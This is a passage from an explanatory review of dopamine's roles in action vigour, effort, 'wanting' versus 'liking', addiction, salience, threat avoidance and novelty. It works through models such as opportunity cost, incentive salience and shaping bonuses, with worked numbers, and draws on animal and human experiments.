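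Looking-back theory also has difficulty explaining why the ramps faded in the experiment by Guru and colleagues. Floeder and colleagues found that ramps stayed stable over eight days of tones, and could only speculate about why long practice on a track would weaken them.

### The best speed for an action

The average rate of reward matters for a different decision, which is how fast to act. Vigour is the speed, force or frequency of an animal's actions. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2007) explained it by treating time as a resource that an animal uses up.

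Suppose that an action has an effort cost of C divided by the time it takes, so hurrying is expensive. Taking longer has a cost too, because the animal could have been earning other rewards. This is the opportunity cost, and it equals the average reward rate, R, multiplied by the time taken:

total cost = C/time + R × time

For C = 4, the total cost is as follows.

| Time taken (seconds) | Total cost when R = 1 | Total cost when R = 4 |
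|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 17 |

The best time is 2 seconds when R is 1 and 1 second when R is 4. In general, the total is lowest where its rate of change with time is zero:

−C/time² + R = 0

best time = √(C/R)

A fourfold increase in the reward rate therefore halves the best time. Since R covers everything the animal is earning, a high R should speed up all its actions, including those unrelated to the reward. R also depends on how fast the animal works, so the full model solves for the best speed and the reward rate together.

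Niv and colleagues proposed that tonic dopamine represents the average reward rate, R. If so, an animal with very little dopamine would act slowly because its brain estimates that it loses little reward by taking longer, even if its muscles are healthy.

Some early evidence fits this proposal well. Hamid and colleagues measured dopamine in rats minute by minute and found that it rose and fell with both the reward rate and how quickly the rats started work. But faster measurements by Mohebi and colleagues showed that rapid changes in reward expectation could produce the same slow pattern.

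*Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity* reports the opposite result in a task where mice had to judge when to lick and tended to earn less if they licked early. When the reward rate was higher, their baseline dopamine was lower and they licked later. The later licks are expected when waiting earns more, but the lower dopamine counts against the idea that tonic dopamine always reflects the reward rate. It fits better with the idea that dopamine makes movement more likely, since low dopamine may have delayed the licks and the delay may have increased the rewards.

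People also change their speed from one movement to the next, which an average over minutes can't explain. *The effects of pramipexole on motivational vigour during a saccade task* describes experiments in which eye movements towards a target were faster when a reward was guaranteed than when there was none, and faster still when the reward depended on performance. In people with Parkinson's disease, a dose of dopamine medication strengthened the effect of rewards that depended on performance but weakened the effect of guaranteed ones.

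### Choosing whether to make an effort

An animal also has to decide whether a reward is worth the work. John Salamone and colleagues gave rats a choice between pressing a lever many times for a food they like and eating freely available ordinary chow. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* explains that rats normally press the lever, but switch to the chow after losing dopamine in the accumbens or receiving a drug that blocks D1 or D2 receptors. Tetrabenazine, which interferes with the storage of dopamine for release, has the same effect. In a T-shaped maze with a barrier in front of the larger reward, treated rats more often choose the smaller reward, which they can reach without climbing.

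The rats still eat and can still tell a large reward from a small one, so they haven't simply lost their appetite. Dopamine seems to affect how much work they will do for food more than how much they enjoy it.

There is little direct evidence that dopamine represents the effort an action will take. *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?* discusses a test by Gan and colleagues, who measured dopamine in the accumbens core while cues signalled which options were available. The standard option was 16 lever presses for one food pellet. The alternative differed in either the work (2 or 32 presses) or the reward (4 pellets or none). Dopamine followed the size of the reward but mostly not the number of presses, except when the work was unusually light. By signalling the benefit, dopamine may therefore help an animal decide how much effort is justified, while other signals indicate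 the effort required.

Mental effort seems to depend on dopamine in a similar way. Westbrook and colleagues (2020) offered people money to do memory tasks of varying difficulty and used PET to estimate how much dopamine each person's striatum could make. Those with higher capacity were more willing to take on harder tasks for more money. The stimulant methylphenidate, which raises dopamine, increased this willingness more in people with lower capacity. Measurements of where people looked while deciding suggested that dopamine made them give more weight to a task's benefits relative to its costs. Methylphenidate also raises noradrenaline, which may account for part of its effect, but sulpiride, which acts selectively on dopamine D2 receptors, had a similar effect.

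### Whether fast dopamine sets the speed of a movement

Many observations link brief changes in dopamine to speed of movement. In *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation*, the rise in dopamine just before a rat began a learned sequence of actions predicted how fast the rat would perform it. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* looked for signs of prediction error in how fast people reached for a target. According to Neuroscience News, people sped up after an outcome that was uncertain and better than expected, and repeated successes made their movements faster overall. These changes in speed match what a dopamine error signal would produce, but this is indirect evidence that dopamine caused them.

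Liu and colleagues (2025) used mice that pressed a weighted lever for water to test whether a burst of dopamine sets the strength of a movement. If it does, the burst should come just before a forceful press. ScienceBlog reports that dopamine often dipped slightly as the movement began. Activating or silencing dopamine neurons during a press didn't change its speed or strength. McGill University, where the team works, describes dopamine as a background support that makes movement possible (*New evidence challenges understanding of Parkinson's disease*, 2025). This would help explain why levodopa, which raises the overall supply of dopamine, relieves slowness in Parkinson's disease.

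In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dopamine dynamics are dispensable for movement but promote reward responses*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) bred mice whose dopamine neurons lacked RIM, a protein that organises the sites where dopamine leaves the cell. Losing RIM disrupted the fast dopamine release that action potentials trigger. These mice, too, could still start movements, but their reward-directed behaviour was impaired.

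Neither result rules out the possibility that fast dopamine affects whether or when an animal acts. Liu and colleagues measured presses that were already under way, while Hamid and colleagues measured how readily rats began to work for a reward. If dopamine and speed both rise over a run of good trials, dopamine's effect on the next action could also look like control of the present one.

*A mechanism linking dopamine’s roles in reinforcement, movement and motivation* gives direct evidence of such a delayed influence. Animals chose when to move, and a single burst of dopamine at the reward changed the timing of their next movement. A larger burst made it earlier and a smaller one made it later, whether the burst was natural or artificial. If dopamine had only reinforced the successful action, the animals should have repeated the same timing. The timing also changed too quickly, and shifted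 too easily in both directions, for gradual strengthening of synapses to be a likely cause. The experimenters suggest that dopamine changes how readily the receiving neurons fire, as Lahiri and Bevan found for D1 neurons in brain slices. AiF's *Ученые выяснили, как дофамин заставляет людей двигаться* (2026) reports similar optogenetic evidence that dopamine affects movement directly, and that the size of the effect depends on the situation and the level of motivation.

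## Wanting, liking and the pull of cues

A rat that works harder for sugar when its dopamine is high might enjoy the sugar more, or it might pursue it more without enjoying it more. Lever presses, choices and the amount eaten can't distinguish these possibilities, because they all measure pursuit.

Liking is an animal's pleasure reaction when it gets a reward. Incentive salience is the property of a cue or reward that makes an animal attend to it, approach it and seek it. Berridge and Robinson call this "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes as a cognitive desire with a definite goal. For example, someone may sincerely want to give up smoking while the sight of a cigarette triggers "wanting".

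### Measuring pleasure from the face

Babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and apes, monkeys and rats make related faces. In the taste reactivity test, an experimenter runs a solution through a tube into a rat's mouth, films the rat, and counts its reactions in the slowed-down video. Tongue protrusions and paw licks count as liking, and gapes, headshakes and chin rubs count as disgust. The rat doesn't have to approach or choose anything, so the test can measure liking even in an animal that seeks nothing, though it can't show what the rat consciously feels.

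Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a toxin to destroy the dopamine axons leading to the striatum. They studied 12 rats that stopped eating and had to be fed through a stomach tube. Eight had lost more than 98 percent of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum, and three of these had lost more than 99 percent in both the dorsal striatum and the accumbens. The rats still showed normal liking for sugar, with more reactions to a stronger solution, and normal disgust at bitter quinine.

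The brainstem can produce these reactions without the forebrain, so Berridge and Robinson tested whether they were only reflexes. They gave the rats a new sweet solution three times, each time followed by an injection that made them ill. A rat whose brainstem is cut off from its forebrain can't learn to dislike a taste, but the dopamine-depleted rats came to gape at the solution as much as healthy rats did. Their forebrains were evidently still evaluating tastes, and the rats had learned a new dislike with very little dopamine. The experiment did not test whether they could learn a new liking.

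Extra dopamine, by contrast, increases pursuit. Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice with only a tenth of the usual amount of the protein that clears dopamine from synapses, and so 70 percent more dopamine there. On a runway leading to a sweet reward, these mice set off sooner, paused less and resisted distractions better than normal mice, but they did not show more liking reactions to sugar. They also learned the task in fewer trials, so better learning could explain part of their eagerness.

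### Where liking can be raised

Opioids can increase liking, but only in small areas called hedonic hotspots. The hotspot in the accumbens shell is about one cubic millimetre in rats. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, stimulating opioid receptors there can triple liking reactions to sugar, while the same treatment elsewhere in the shell makes rats eat more without liking the food more. Cannabis-like molecules also increase liking in this hotspot, but Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler prevented the increase by blocking opioid receptors (*Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, 2018).

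Other hotspots lie in the ventral pallidum (which receives much of the accumbens' output), the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and the brainstem. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) describe another in the part of the ventral striatum that receives information about smells. An opioid drug increased liking for sugar when injected near the midline there, but slightly reduced it when injected farther out. The injections never produced liking reactions before the rats received sugar, so the hotspot seems to amplify pleasure in a taste rather than create pleasure on its own.

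### Dopamine and pleasure in people

People with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine, yet they rate sugar and milkshakes as pleasant as other people do, even when they are apathetic about seeking rewards. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, volunteers took a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo before receiving food or gentle touch. Volunteers on either blocker made less effort to get the rewards, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions when they received rewards they liked. This closely matches the results in rats, although neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards.

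To test whether dopamine affects the enjoyment of music, Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people levodopa (which raises dopamine), risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) and a placebo in separate sessions. Levodopa increased both the pleasure people took in music and the money they would pay for it, and risperidone reduced both. Risperidone also acts on serotonin receptors, but that would not explain the effect of levodopa. Much of the pleasure of music may come from anticipating what comes next, so dopamine could affect enjoyment by changing "wanting" during the piece. The claim that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure is well supported for tastes but may not hold for every pleasure.

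Edmund Rolls doubts that the brain needs separate systems for wanting and liking. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he argues that it is more efficient for genes to specify a goal once and for that specification to produce both pursuit and pleasure. This could explain why the two usually go together, but not why destroying dopamine axons abolishes pursuit and spares pleasure. Matan Cohen and Shir Atzil propose a different division, in which dopamine mobilises the body's energy to meet a demand and opioids return the body to an energy-efficient resting state, according to AlphaGalileo's *Brain’s Reward System May Be About Energy, Not Pleasure, Study Finds* (2026).

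### Seeking a taste that was always disgusting

If "wanting" were simply stored value, a cue that had only ever predicted something unpleasant should repel an animal until the animal had a better experience. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested this with salt in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (2013). Whenever one metal lever entered the cage, a 9 percent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, flowed into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

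After at least 50 pairings with each solution, injections depleted the rats' sodium for the first time in their lives. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, even though the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other levers did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more active. When their sodium returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

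Cached value can't change this way, because nothing had happened since the last unpleasant trial to produce an error.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula in which the state of the body alters learned value at once. They add a factor κ (kappa) in one of two ways:

"wanting" = κ × r + γ × V(next)

"wanting" = r + log κ + γ × V(next)

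Here r is the reward linked directly to the present cue. When κ is 1, both formulas give the ordinary learned value. Suppose the salt lever has an r of −1 and no further reward follows. If a need for salt raises κ to 10, multiplying r by κ gives −10, which would make the lever even more repellent. Adding the natural logarithm of κ, about 2.3, to r gives 1.3, so the lever becomes attractive. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt can leave the value of the sugar lever unchanged.

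A negative multiplier could also make the lever attractive, but it would reverse the order of preference among several salty solutions, making the most disgusting one the most attractive. Adding the same amount to each solution's value keeps the order. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when a reward only becomes stronger or weaker, as when a drug increases the appeal of sugar.

Researchers tested the multiplying formula with two cues that came in sequence before sugar. If r is 1, γ is 0.8 and κ rises from 1 to 2, "wanting" for the second cue rises from 1 to 2, while for the first it stays at 0.8. This is because κ multiplies only the reward that comes next. Prediction error should instead be largest at the first cue, which signals that sugar is coming. Amphetamine, and earlier repeated doses of it, mainly increased the response of neurons in the ventral pallidum to the second cue. This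 fits the formula, but researchers must still choose between adding and multiplying, and estimate κ from the behaviour the model is meant to explain.

### Whether prediction errors can explain the salt result

McClure, Daw and Montague (2003), in *A computational substrate for incentive salience*, tried to link "wanting" to prediction errors. In their model, incentive salience is the learned value itself. Dopamine prediction errors train this value and also bias the animal towards actions that lead to valuable situations. The model can't explain the salt result, because an animal would have to taste salt in its new state before the value could change.

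An animal that infers value doesn't have this problem. If it remembers that the lever brings a salty taste, it can work out what that taste is worth now. Mike Robinson and Berridge agree that the rats must have used such a memory. But they object that in most accounts of inferred value, an outcome's worth also comes from experience, and the rats' only experience of the salt was bad. They also cite experiments in which sodium-deprived rats did not choose an action that had earned salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. Bodily need may therefore change the pull of a cue more readily than a plan.

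*Reward Bases* proposes a solution that still uses prediction errors, in which the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights each value by the body's current need. Suppose a lever predicts 1 unit of saltiness and no sweetness. If saltiness has a weight of −1 in a healthy rat and +1 in a rat short of sodium, the lever's value changes from −1 to +1 as soon as the need arises. The rat could have learned to predict saltiness from ordinary prediction errors. The salt experiment is therefore strong evidence against a single stored value for each cue, but not against learning from prediction errors.

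The body's needs also affect how dopamine neurons respond to salt itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that VTA dopamine activity fell below its resting level when healthy rats tasted salt and rose sharply when sodium-deprived rats did. It is less clear whether dopamine made the lever attractive before the rats tasted anything. Mike Robinson and Berridge found a much larger number of recently active cells in the VTA and accumbens of rats that had both the need and the cue, but they did not identify the VTA cells as dopamine neurons or block dopamine.

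### When the cue defeats the goal

Approaching signs of food usually brings an animal closer to food. Wayne Hershberger (1986) reversed this for chicks by making a food cup move in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. Walking towards the cup widened the gap, so the chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it. They kept chasing it anyway.

Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, described similar failures in 1961. A raccoon learned to drop a coin into a container for food. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the container, much as raccoons handle food, although this delayed its meal. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but over the following weeks they increasingly dropped the coins, pushed them along with their snouts and tossed them in the air. These are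 trainers' observations, not controlled experiments. Still, under the law of effect, behaviour that delays food should fade, but this behaviour increased. The coins had probably become cues for food, so the animals responded to them as they would to food.

When a lever signals food, some rats approach the lever and others go to the food dish. Psychologists call the first group sign-trackers and the second goal-trackers. In the usual test, the food arrives whatever the rat does, and both groups learn that the lever predicts it.

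Shelly Flagel and colleagues (2011) measured dopamine in the accumbens core of rats bred to favour either sign-tracking or goal-tracking. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, as temporal-difference learning predicts. In goal-trackers, the dopamine response did not shift from the food to the lever, although these rats learned their response just as reliably. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is needed for learning that makes a cue attractive, but not for all learning about what the cue predicts. Their drug experiment, described earlier, supported this conclusion, subject to the doubts Roughley and Killcross raised.

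A rat's type also doesn't determine how it responds to every cue. In the salt experiment, rats that had been goal-trackers in the usual test approached the salt lever as readily as sign-trackers did. The solution flowed directly into their mouths, so there was no dish to visit.

### Pavlovian bias in people

People show a milder form of the chicks' difficulty. Pavlovian bias is the tendency to act when expecting reward and to hold back when expecting punishment, whatever the situation requires. Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012) measured it with four pictures. Two required a button press, one to win money and one to avoid losing it. The other two required the person not to press, again either to win or to avoid a loss. When people could win money, they learned to press much better than they learned to hold back. When they could lose money, they learned to hold back better than they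 learned to press.

In models of this task, the tendency to press is roughly:

tendency to press = learned value of pressing + bias × value of the picture

Suppose someone has learned that pressing is worth 0 and holding back is worth 0.5, which makes the picture worth 0.5. With a bias of 1.2, the tendency to press is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which exceeds the 0.5 for holding back, so the person is more likely to press despite having learned that it is the worse choice. *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent* used models of this kind and found that people differ reliably in the size of the bias.

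In brain scans by Guitart-Masip and colleagues, people who learned all four responses well showed more activity than others in a part of the frontal cortex involved in stopping actions. This suggests that they had to overcome the bias rather than that they lacked it.

Sign-tracking is harder to measure in people, who seldom gnaw at cues as rats do. Daniel Schad and colleagues (2020) tracked people's eyes while they viewed pictures that predicted money. Some looked more at the picture, and others at the place where the money would appear. Those who looked more at the picture had clearer brain responses resembling reward prediction errors, while the others showed more response to surprising events in general. This resembles the difference between Flagel and colleagues' rats, though functional MRI can't show that dopamine was responsible. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years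 On* (Terry Robinson and Berridge, 2024) also cites studies that link sign-tracking in people to impulsivity.

### Addiction as excessive "wanting"

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction is a disorder of "wanting". Repeated, intermittent use of a drug makes the dopamine system of susceptible people respond more strongly, a change called sensitisation, which can last for months or years. Because dopamine drives "wanting" and not liking, cues for the drug become more attractive while the pleasure stays the same or declines. (Some people with Parkinson's disease also begin to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that act on dopamine.)

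The older theory that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal explains some drug use, but people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and stopping cocaine may cause only mild, brief symptoms. The theory that addiction is a habit that cues trigger automatically may explain lighting a cigarette without thinking, but not the new plans people make to find money and a seller.

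Evidence for "wanting" without liking comes from cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported that neither had any effect, yet pressed the cocaine button more. A meta-analysis that Terry Robinson and Berridge cite found that each one-unit rise in measures of craving and responses to cues more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. This shows that craving and responses to cues predict drug use and relapse, but not that sensitised dopamine produces them.

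David Redish (2004) explained addiction through prediction errors instead. Redish suggested that a drug such as cocaine, unlike a natural reward, adds a dopamine surge, D, that no expectation can cancel:

error = the larger of (r + γV(next) − V(now) + D) and D

Suppose r is 1, D is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and nothing follows the drug. The value of the cue that predicts the drug rises from 0 to 0.75, 1.13 and 1.38 over three trials, and by 0.25 on every trial after that. If D were extra reward, the cue's value would settle at 1.5. Because the error in Redish's model never falls below D, its value grows without limit, and the drug should eventually outweigh any other reward.

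This implies that an added cue should gain value even when another cue already predicts the cocaine, because there is still an error to learn from. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues (2007) tested this in rats and found that the first cue did block learning about the second. Expected cocaine therefore doesn't seem to act like direct stimulation of dopamine neurons, which kept driving learning in Usypchuk and colleagues' experiment when the rats could expect it.

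Redish's theory also does not easily explain why many people use drugs without becoming addicted. Of those who try heroin, 25 to 40 percent become addicted. If every dose raises the drug's value, most regular users should be moving toward addiction, unless the size of the dopamine surge differs greatly between them. A basic assumption of incentive sensitisation is that people differ in susceptibility, and rats do differ widely in how easily they become sensitised.

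The main difficulty for incentive sensitisation is that brain scans of people who have stopped using cocaine often show less dopamine release than usual in response to a stimulant, when the theory predicts more. Terry Robinson and Berridge reply that people don't expect drugs in a laboratory, and that such settings suppress the sensitised response. This reply could explain away almost any negative result, but it has some independent support. Cocaine users who prepared the drug with their own equipment showed a sensitised dopamine response, while studies without the equipment did not find one.

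Magalie Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94 percent preferred the saccharin. Most did so even after they had become sensitised to cocaine or had learned to take large amounts of it. This is strong evidence against the idea that a drug's value grows without limit, and it shows that sensitisation alone doesn't make most rats prefer cocaine. The few that did prefer it may be the susceptible individuals that incentive sensitisation theory describes, but the theory would need a way to identify them before they choose.

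## Salience, threat, novelty and information

Incentive salience attracts an animal to a cue. In most other dopamine research, salience means importance, whether good or bad, so a sudden pain is highly salient even though it doesn't attract the animal. Dopamine neurons sometimes respond to pain, to unfamiliar objects and to cues that don't affect the upcoming reward. Several theories therefore hold that at least some of these neurons signal something other than reward prediction error.

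Motivational salience is the size of an event's value, whether positive or negative, so it is high for both a large reward and a severe punishment. Physical salience is the intensity of a stimulus, such as the loudness of a tone. A stimulus is novel if the animal has never encountered it. A threat is possible harm from something in the surroundings, such as a predator, so a bitter taste is unpleasant but not a threat. Information reduces uncertainty about what will happen, so a cue that leaves the odds unchanged is uninformative.

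If dopamine signalled only one of these quantities, and punishment counted as negative reward, dopamine should change as follows.

| Quantity signalled | Unexpected air puff to the face | New, harmless object | Familiar, uninformative cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | Falls | No change | No change |
| Motivational salience | Rises | No change unless the object proves important | No change |
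| Physical salience | Rises | Rises if the object is large, bright or loud | Rises if the cue is bright or loud |
| Novelty | Rises only while air puffs are unfamiliar | Rises, then fades with repetition | No change |
| Threat | Rises | Rises if the animal treats unknown things as dangerous | No change |
| Reward prediction error, with information as a reward | Falls | No change | Falls if the animal expected to learn something |

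### Neurons excited by both good and bad cues

In *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) recorded 103 probable dopamine neurons in two monkeys. In some blocks of trials, three pictures predicted apple juice with probabilities of 100, 50 and 0 percent. In other blocks, three pictures predicted an air puff to the face with the same probabilities.

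The picture that always preceded an air puff inhibited 24 neurons, excited 38 and had no clear effect on 41. In the inhibited group, firing rose with the probability of juice and fell with the probability of an air puff, as a value signal should. In the excited group, firing rose with both probabilities, which fits motivational salience. The excited cells tended to lie in the upper, outer part of the substantia nigra, while the inhibited cells lay lower and nearer the midline, some in the VTA.

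When the air puff itself came without warning, it inhibited 47 neurons and excited only 11. A motivational salience signal should respond to a punishment at least as strongly as to a cue for it, so salience describes the responses to cues better than the responses to outcomes. Even so, Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010) later proposed in *Dopamine in motivational control* that dopamine neurons come in several types, which belong to different brain networks and play different roles in motivation.

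### A brief response before the value is known

Schultz argues in *Updating dopamine reward signals* that punishment and salience have little activating effect on dopamine neurons when experiments include the right controls. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* explains the remaining responses by dividing them into two parts. The neurons first respond briefly to almost any stimulus, before the brain has identified it. A second response, which reflects reward value, follows within tens or hundreds of milliseconds, before the animal acts. The first response is larger if the stimulus is intense or new, resembles a reward cue, or appears where the animal often gets rewards. If a measurement cannot separate the two responses, a value signal could look like a salience signal.

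Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, show that temporal-difference learning can produce a burst followed by a dip. In an experiment they discuss, a monkey faced two boxes, one that always held food and one that never did. Dopamine neurons fired when either box opened, but for the empty box the burst was smaller and a dip often followed. Suppose the food is worth 2, both boxes open equally often, and the monkey can't immediately tell which one has opened. Value first rises from 0 to 1, the average of the two outcomes, so the error is +1 for either box. The burst at the empty box is thus an ordinary prediction error based on incomplete information. When the monkey recognises the box, value changes to 2 or 0, giving a second error of +1 for the full box and −1 for the empty one, which corresponds to the dip.

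This account explains Matsumoto and Hikosaka's excited neurons less well. These neurons fired more to the picture that always predicted an air puff than to the one that never did, although the first picture was no more like a reward cue than the second. The air puffs also came in blocks without juice, so the monkeys had little reason to expect a reward.

### Perceived salience in the accumbens

Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency*, challenged the reward prediction error theory in the region where the evidence for it is strongest. Using a dLight sensor in mice, they found that foot shocks raised dopamine in the accumbens core, and stronger shocks raised it more. Larger amounts of sugar solution and bitter quinine also raised it more.

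They then taught mice that a tone predicted a shock, and later left out the shock on 20 percent of trials. If dopamine signals reward prediction error, it should fall at the shock and rise when the shock fails to come. Dopamine rose in both cases. An unsigned prediction error would also rise in both cases, but it should rise more when the shock is missing, because a mouse that expects a shock with a probability of 0.8 is wrong by 0.2 when the shock comes and by 0.8 when it doesn't. The dopamine response was instead smaller when the shock was missing.

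Kutlu and colleagues concluded that dopamine signals perceived salience, meaning how intense a stimulus seems to the animal given its novelty and the context. Their evidence was that the dopamine response shrank when they repeated the same shock many times and rose when a new light accompanied the tone, although the light added nothing to what the tone predicted. Kutlu (2022) found that neutral cues also evoke dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core. This release fades as mice get used to the cues, and it affects what the mice later learn.

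Perceived salience is hard to measure separately from dopamine. In another of the 2021 experiments, mice could prevent shocks by poking their noses into a port, and the dopamine response to the shock grew as they got better at preventing it. Perceived salience could explain this growth if shocks stand out more once they become rare, but then it can explain both an increase and a decrease with experience. The Transmitter quotes Namboodiri's warning that the prediction error theory is flexible enough to fit any data, and the same criticism applies to perceived salience.

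Other measurements from the same part of the brain gave conflicting results. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019), in *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, report that air puffs, bitter tastes and missing rewards all reduced the activity of dopamine axons in the ventral striatum of mice, and that tones of varying loudness had no notable effect. The type of punishment can't fully explain the difference, since bitter tastes had opposite effects in the two laboratories. The exact position of the fibre may matter, because *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* reports that both rewards and punishments excite the dopamine axons in the ventral part of the accumbens. Another possible reason is that Kutlu and colleagues measured dopamine release, which can differ from the activity of the neurons that supply it.

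### Threat and the tail of the striatum

The evidence for a different kind of dopamine signal is much stronger in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, which receives input from the auditory and visual cortex. *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (Menegas, Akiti and colleagues, 2018) reports that dopamine axons there respond more to newer or more intense stimuli, but do not follow reward value. An earlier experiment had found a response to water, but Watabe-Uchida and Uchida explain that this response shrank once a masking sound covered the noise of the delivery. Air puffs and loud sounds strongly excited the axons, while bitter tastes and missing rewards did not.

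The same team let mice choose between two ports for water and stimulated dopamine axons as the mice drank at one port. Stimulation in the ventral striatum made mice choose that port more often, and stimulation in the tail of the striatum made them choose it less. After a toxin destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to the tail, mice no longer avoided a port where they received air puffs, but they still avoided a port that gave a bitter taste or less water.

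Motivational salience can't explain these results, because a salience signal would respond to rewards too. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida propose that dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals a threat prediction error, which drives avoidance learning much as reward prediction error drives approach learning. In support, Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) report that dopamine neurons projecting to the tail signal an aversive prediction error, and that animals need these neurons while learning to fear a cue.

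The match with temporal-difference learning is incomplete, since dopamine in the tail did not dip when an expected air puff did not come. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida suggest that the missing dip is useful, because an animal that quickly forgot a danger might not survive its next encounter. This explanation is plausible, but it is post hoc.

Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, made thirsty mice pass a "monster" object to reach water. When a mouse came close, the object moved back and forth and made a loud noise, but it never hurt the mouse. On the first encounter, most mice fled without drinking. They soon began to turn back before the object moved, and over the following days they increasingly went for the water anyway.

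Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the object charged, and it rose more for a large object than for a small one. Mice with larger rises avoided the object more. Six mice that had lost their dopamine axons in the tail got the water from the first trial onward. They hurried back to the shelter as fast as other mice, so they had evidently noticed the object. Conversely, a drug that slowed the reuptake of dopamine in the tail made mice avoid a small object that most untreated mice would pass.

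D1 and D2 neurons in the tail have opposite effects, as they do elsewhere in the striatum, but here D1 neurons promote avoidance. Mice without D1 neurons in the tail avoided the object less. Mice without D2 neurons there avoided it normally on the first day, but their avoidance did not decrease on later days, which suggests that D2 neurons help an animal overcome a threat.

Matsumoto and Hikosaka had to sort neurons by the responses they wanted to explain, but Maite Azcorra and colleagues (2023) sorted them by genes, comparing three subtypes of dopamine neuron in the substantia nigra of mice. Each subtype had its own pattern of responses to rewards, unpleasant stimuli and changes in running speed. The subtype marked by the gene *Anxa1* hardly responded to rewards and was active when the mouse sped up. Recordings that mix these subtypes could make single neurons seem to signal several things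 at once.

Daw, Witten and colleagues have tried to explain this variety with a single theory. In their model, described by The Transmitter, each dopamine neuron receives only some of the brain's information about the world and computes a prediction error from that information alone, while the population as a whole carries the full reward prediction error. This could explain why some neurons respond to sights and others to movement. It is harder to see how the model could explain the tail, where dopamine makes mice avoid whatever came before it.

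### Bonuses for the new

Kakade and Dayan asked how dopamine neurons could respond to novelty and still provide a useful error signal. One possibility is that the brain treats novelty as a reward. With a discount factor of 1, the error becomes:

error = r + n + V(next) − V(now)

Here n is a novelty bonus that shrinks as the situation becomes familiar. The error works as before, except that it now trains the animal to seek new things as well as rewards. This encourages exploration, which an animal needs to find anything better than the best option it already knows.

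The novelty bonus distorts what the animal learns. Suppose a familiar feeder gives 0.5 units of food, and a new one gives 0.3 but carries a novelty bonus of 0.4. The new feeder seems to be worth 0.7, and the animal should keep choosing it until the bonus falls below 0.2.

A shaping bonus avoids this problem. It adds an amount φ (phi) to the value of a new situation instead of to the reward:

error = r + φ(next) − φ(now) + V(next) − V(now)

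If φ is 0.4 at the new feeder and 0 elsewhere, the bonus adds 0.4 to the prediction error when the animal arrives and subtracts 0.4 when it leaves. These sum to 0, so the best long-run choice stays the same. A fixed shaping bonus is equivalent to starting with an optimistic guess about the new feeder, which ordinary learning then corrects. But if the bonus shrinks as the feeder becomes familiar, it may change which choice is best in the long run.

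Kakade and Dayan compared the novelty bonus and the shaping bonus with the firing of a dopamine neuron in a cat that heard a new tone. The neuron fired a burst and then paused. A shaping bonus produces both the burst and the pause from the first trial, while a novelty bonus produces the pause only after some learning. The recording did not show the earliest trials clearly enough to tell which idea was right.

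### When novelty keeps animals away

Both bonuses should draw an animal towards new things. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) tested how mice behave when they can freely explore a new object or stay away. All 26 mice first approached it cautiously, nose forward and tail behind. Some later relaxed and exposed their tails to the object, while others never did. Mice that met a familiar object in an unexpected place relaxed quickly.

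Dopamine in the tail of the striatum made mice less likely to approach the object in a relaxed way. Mice with larger dopamine responses to the object spent less time near it, and mice without dopamine neurons projecting to this region engaged with it more.

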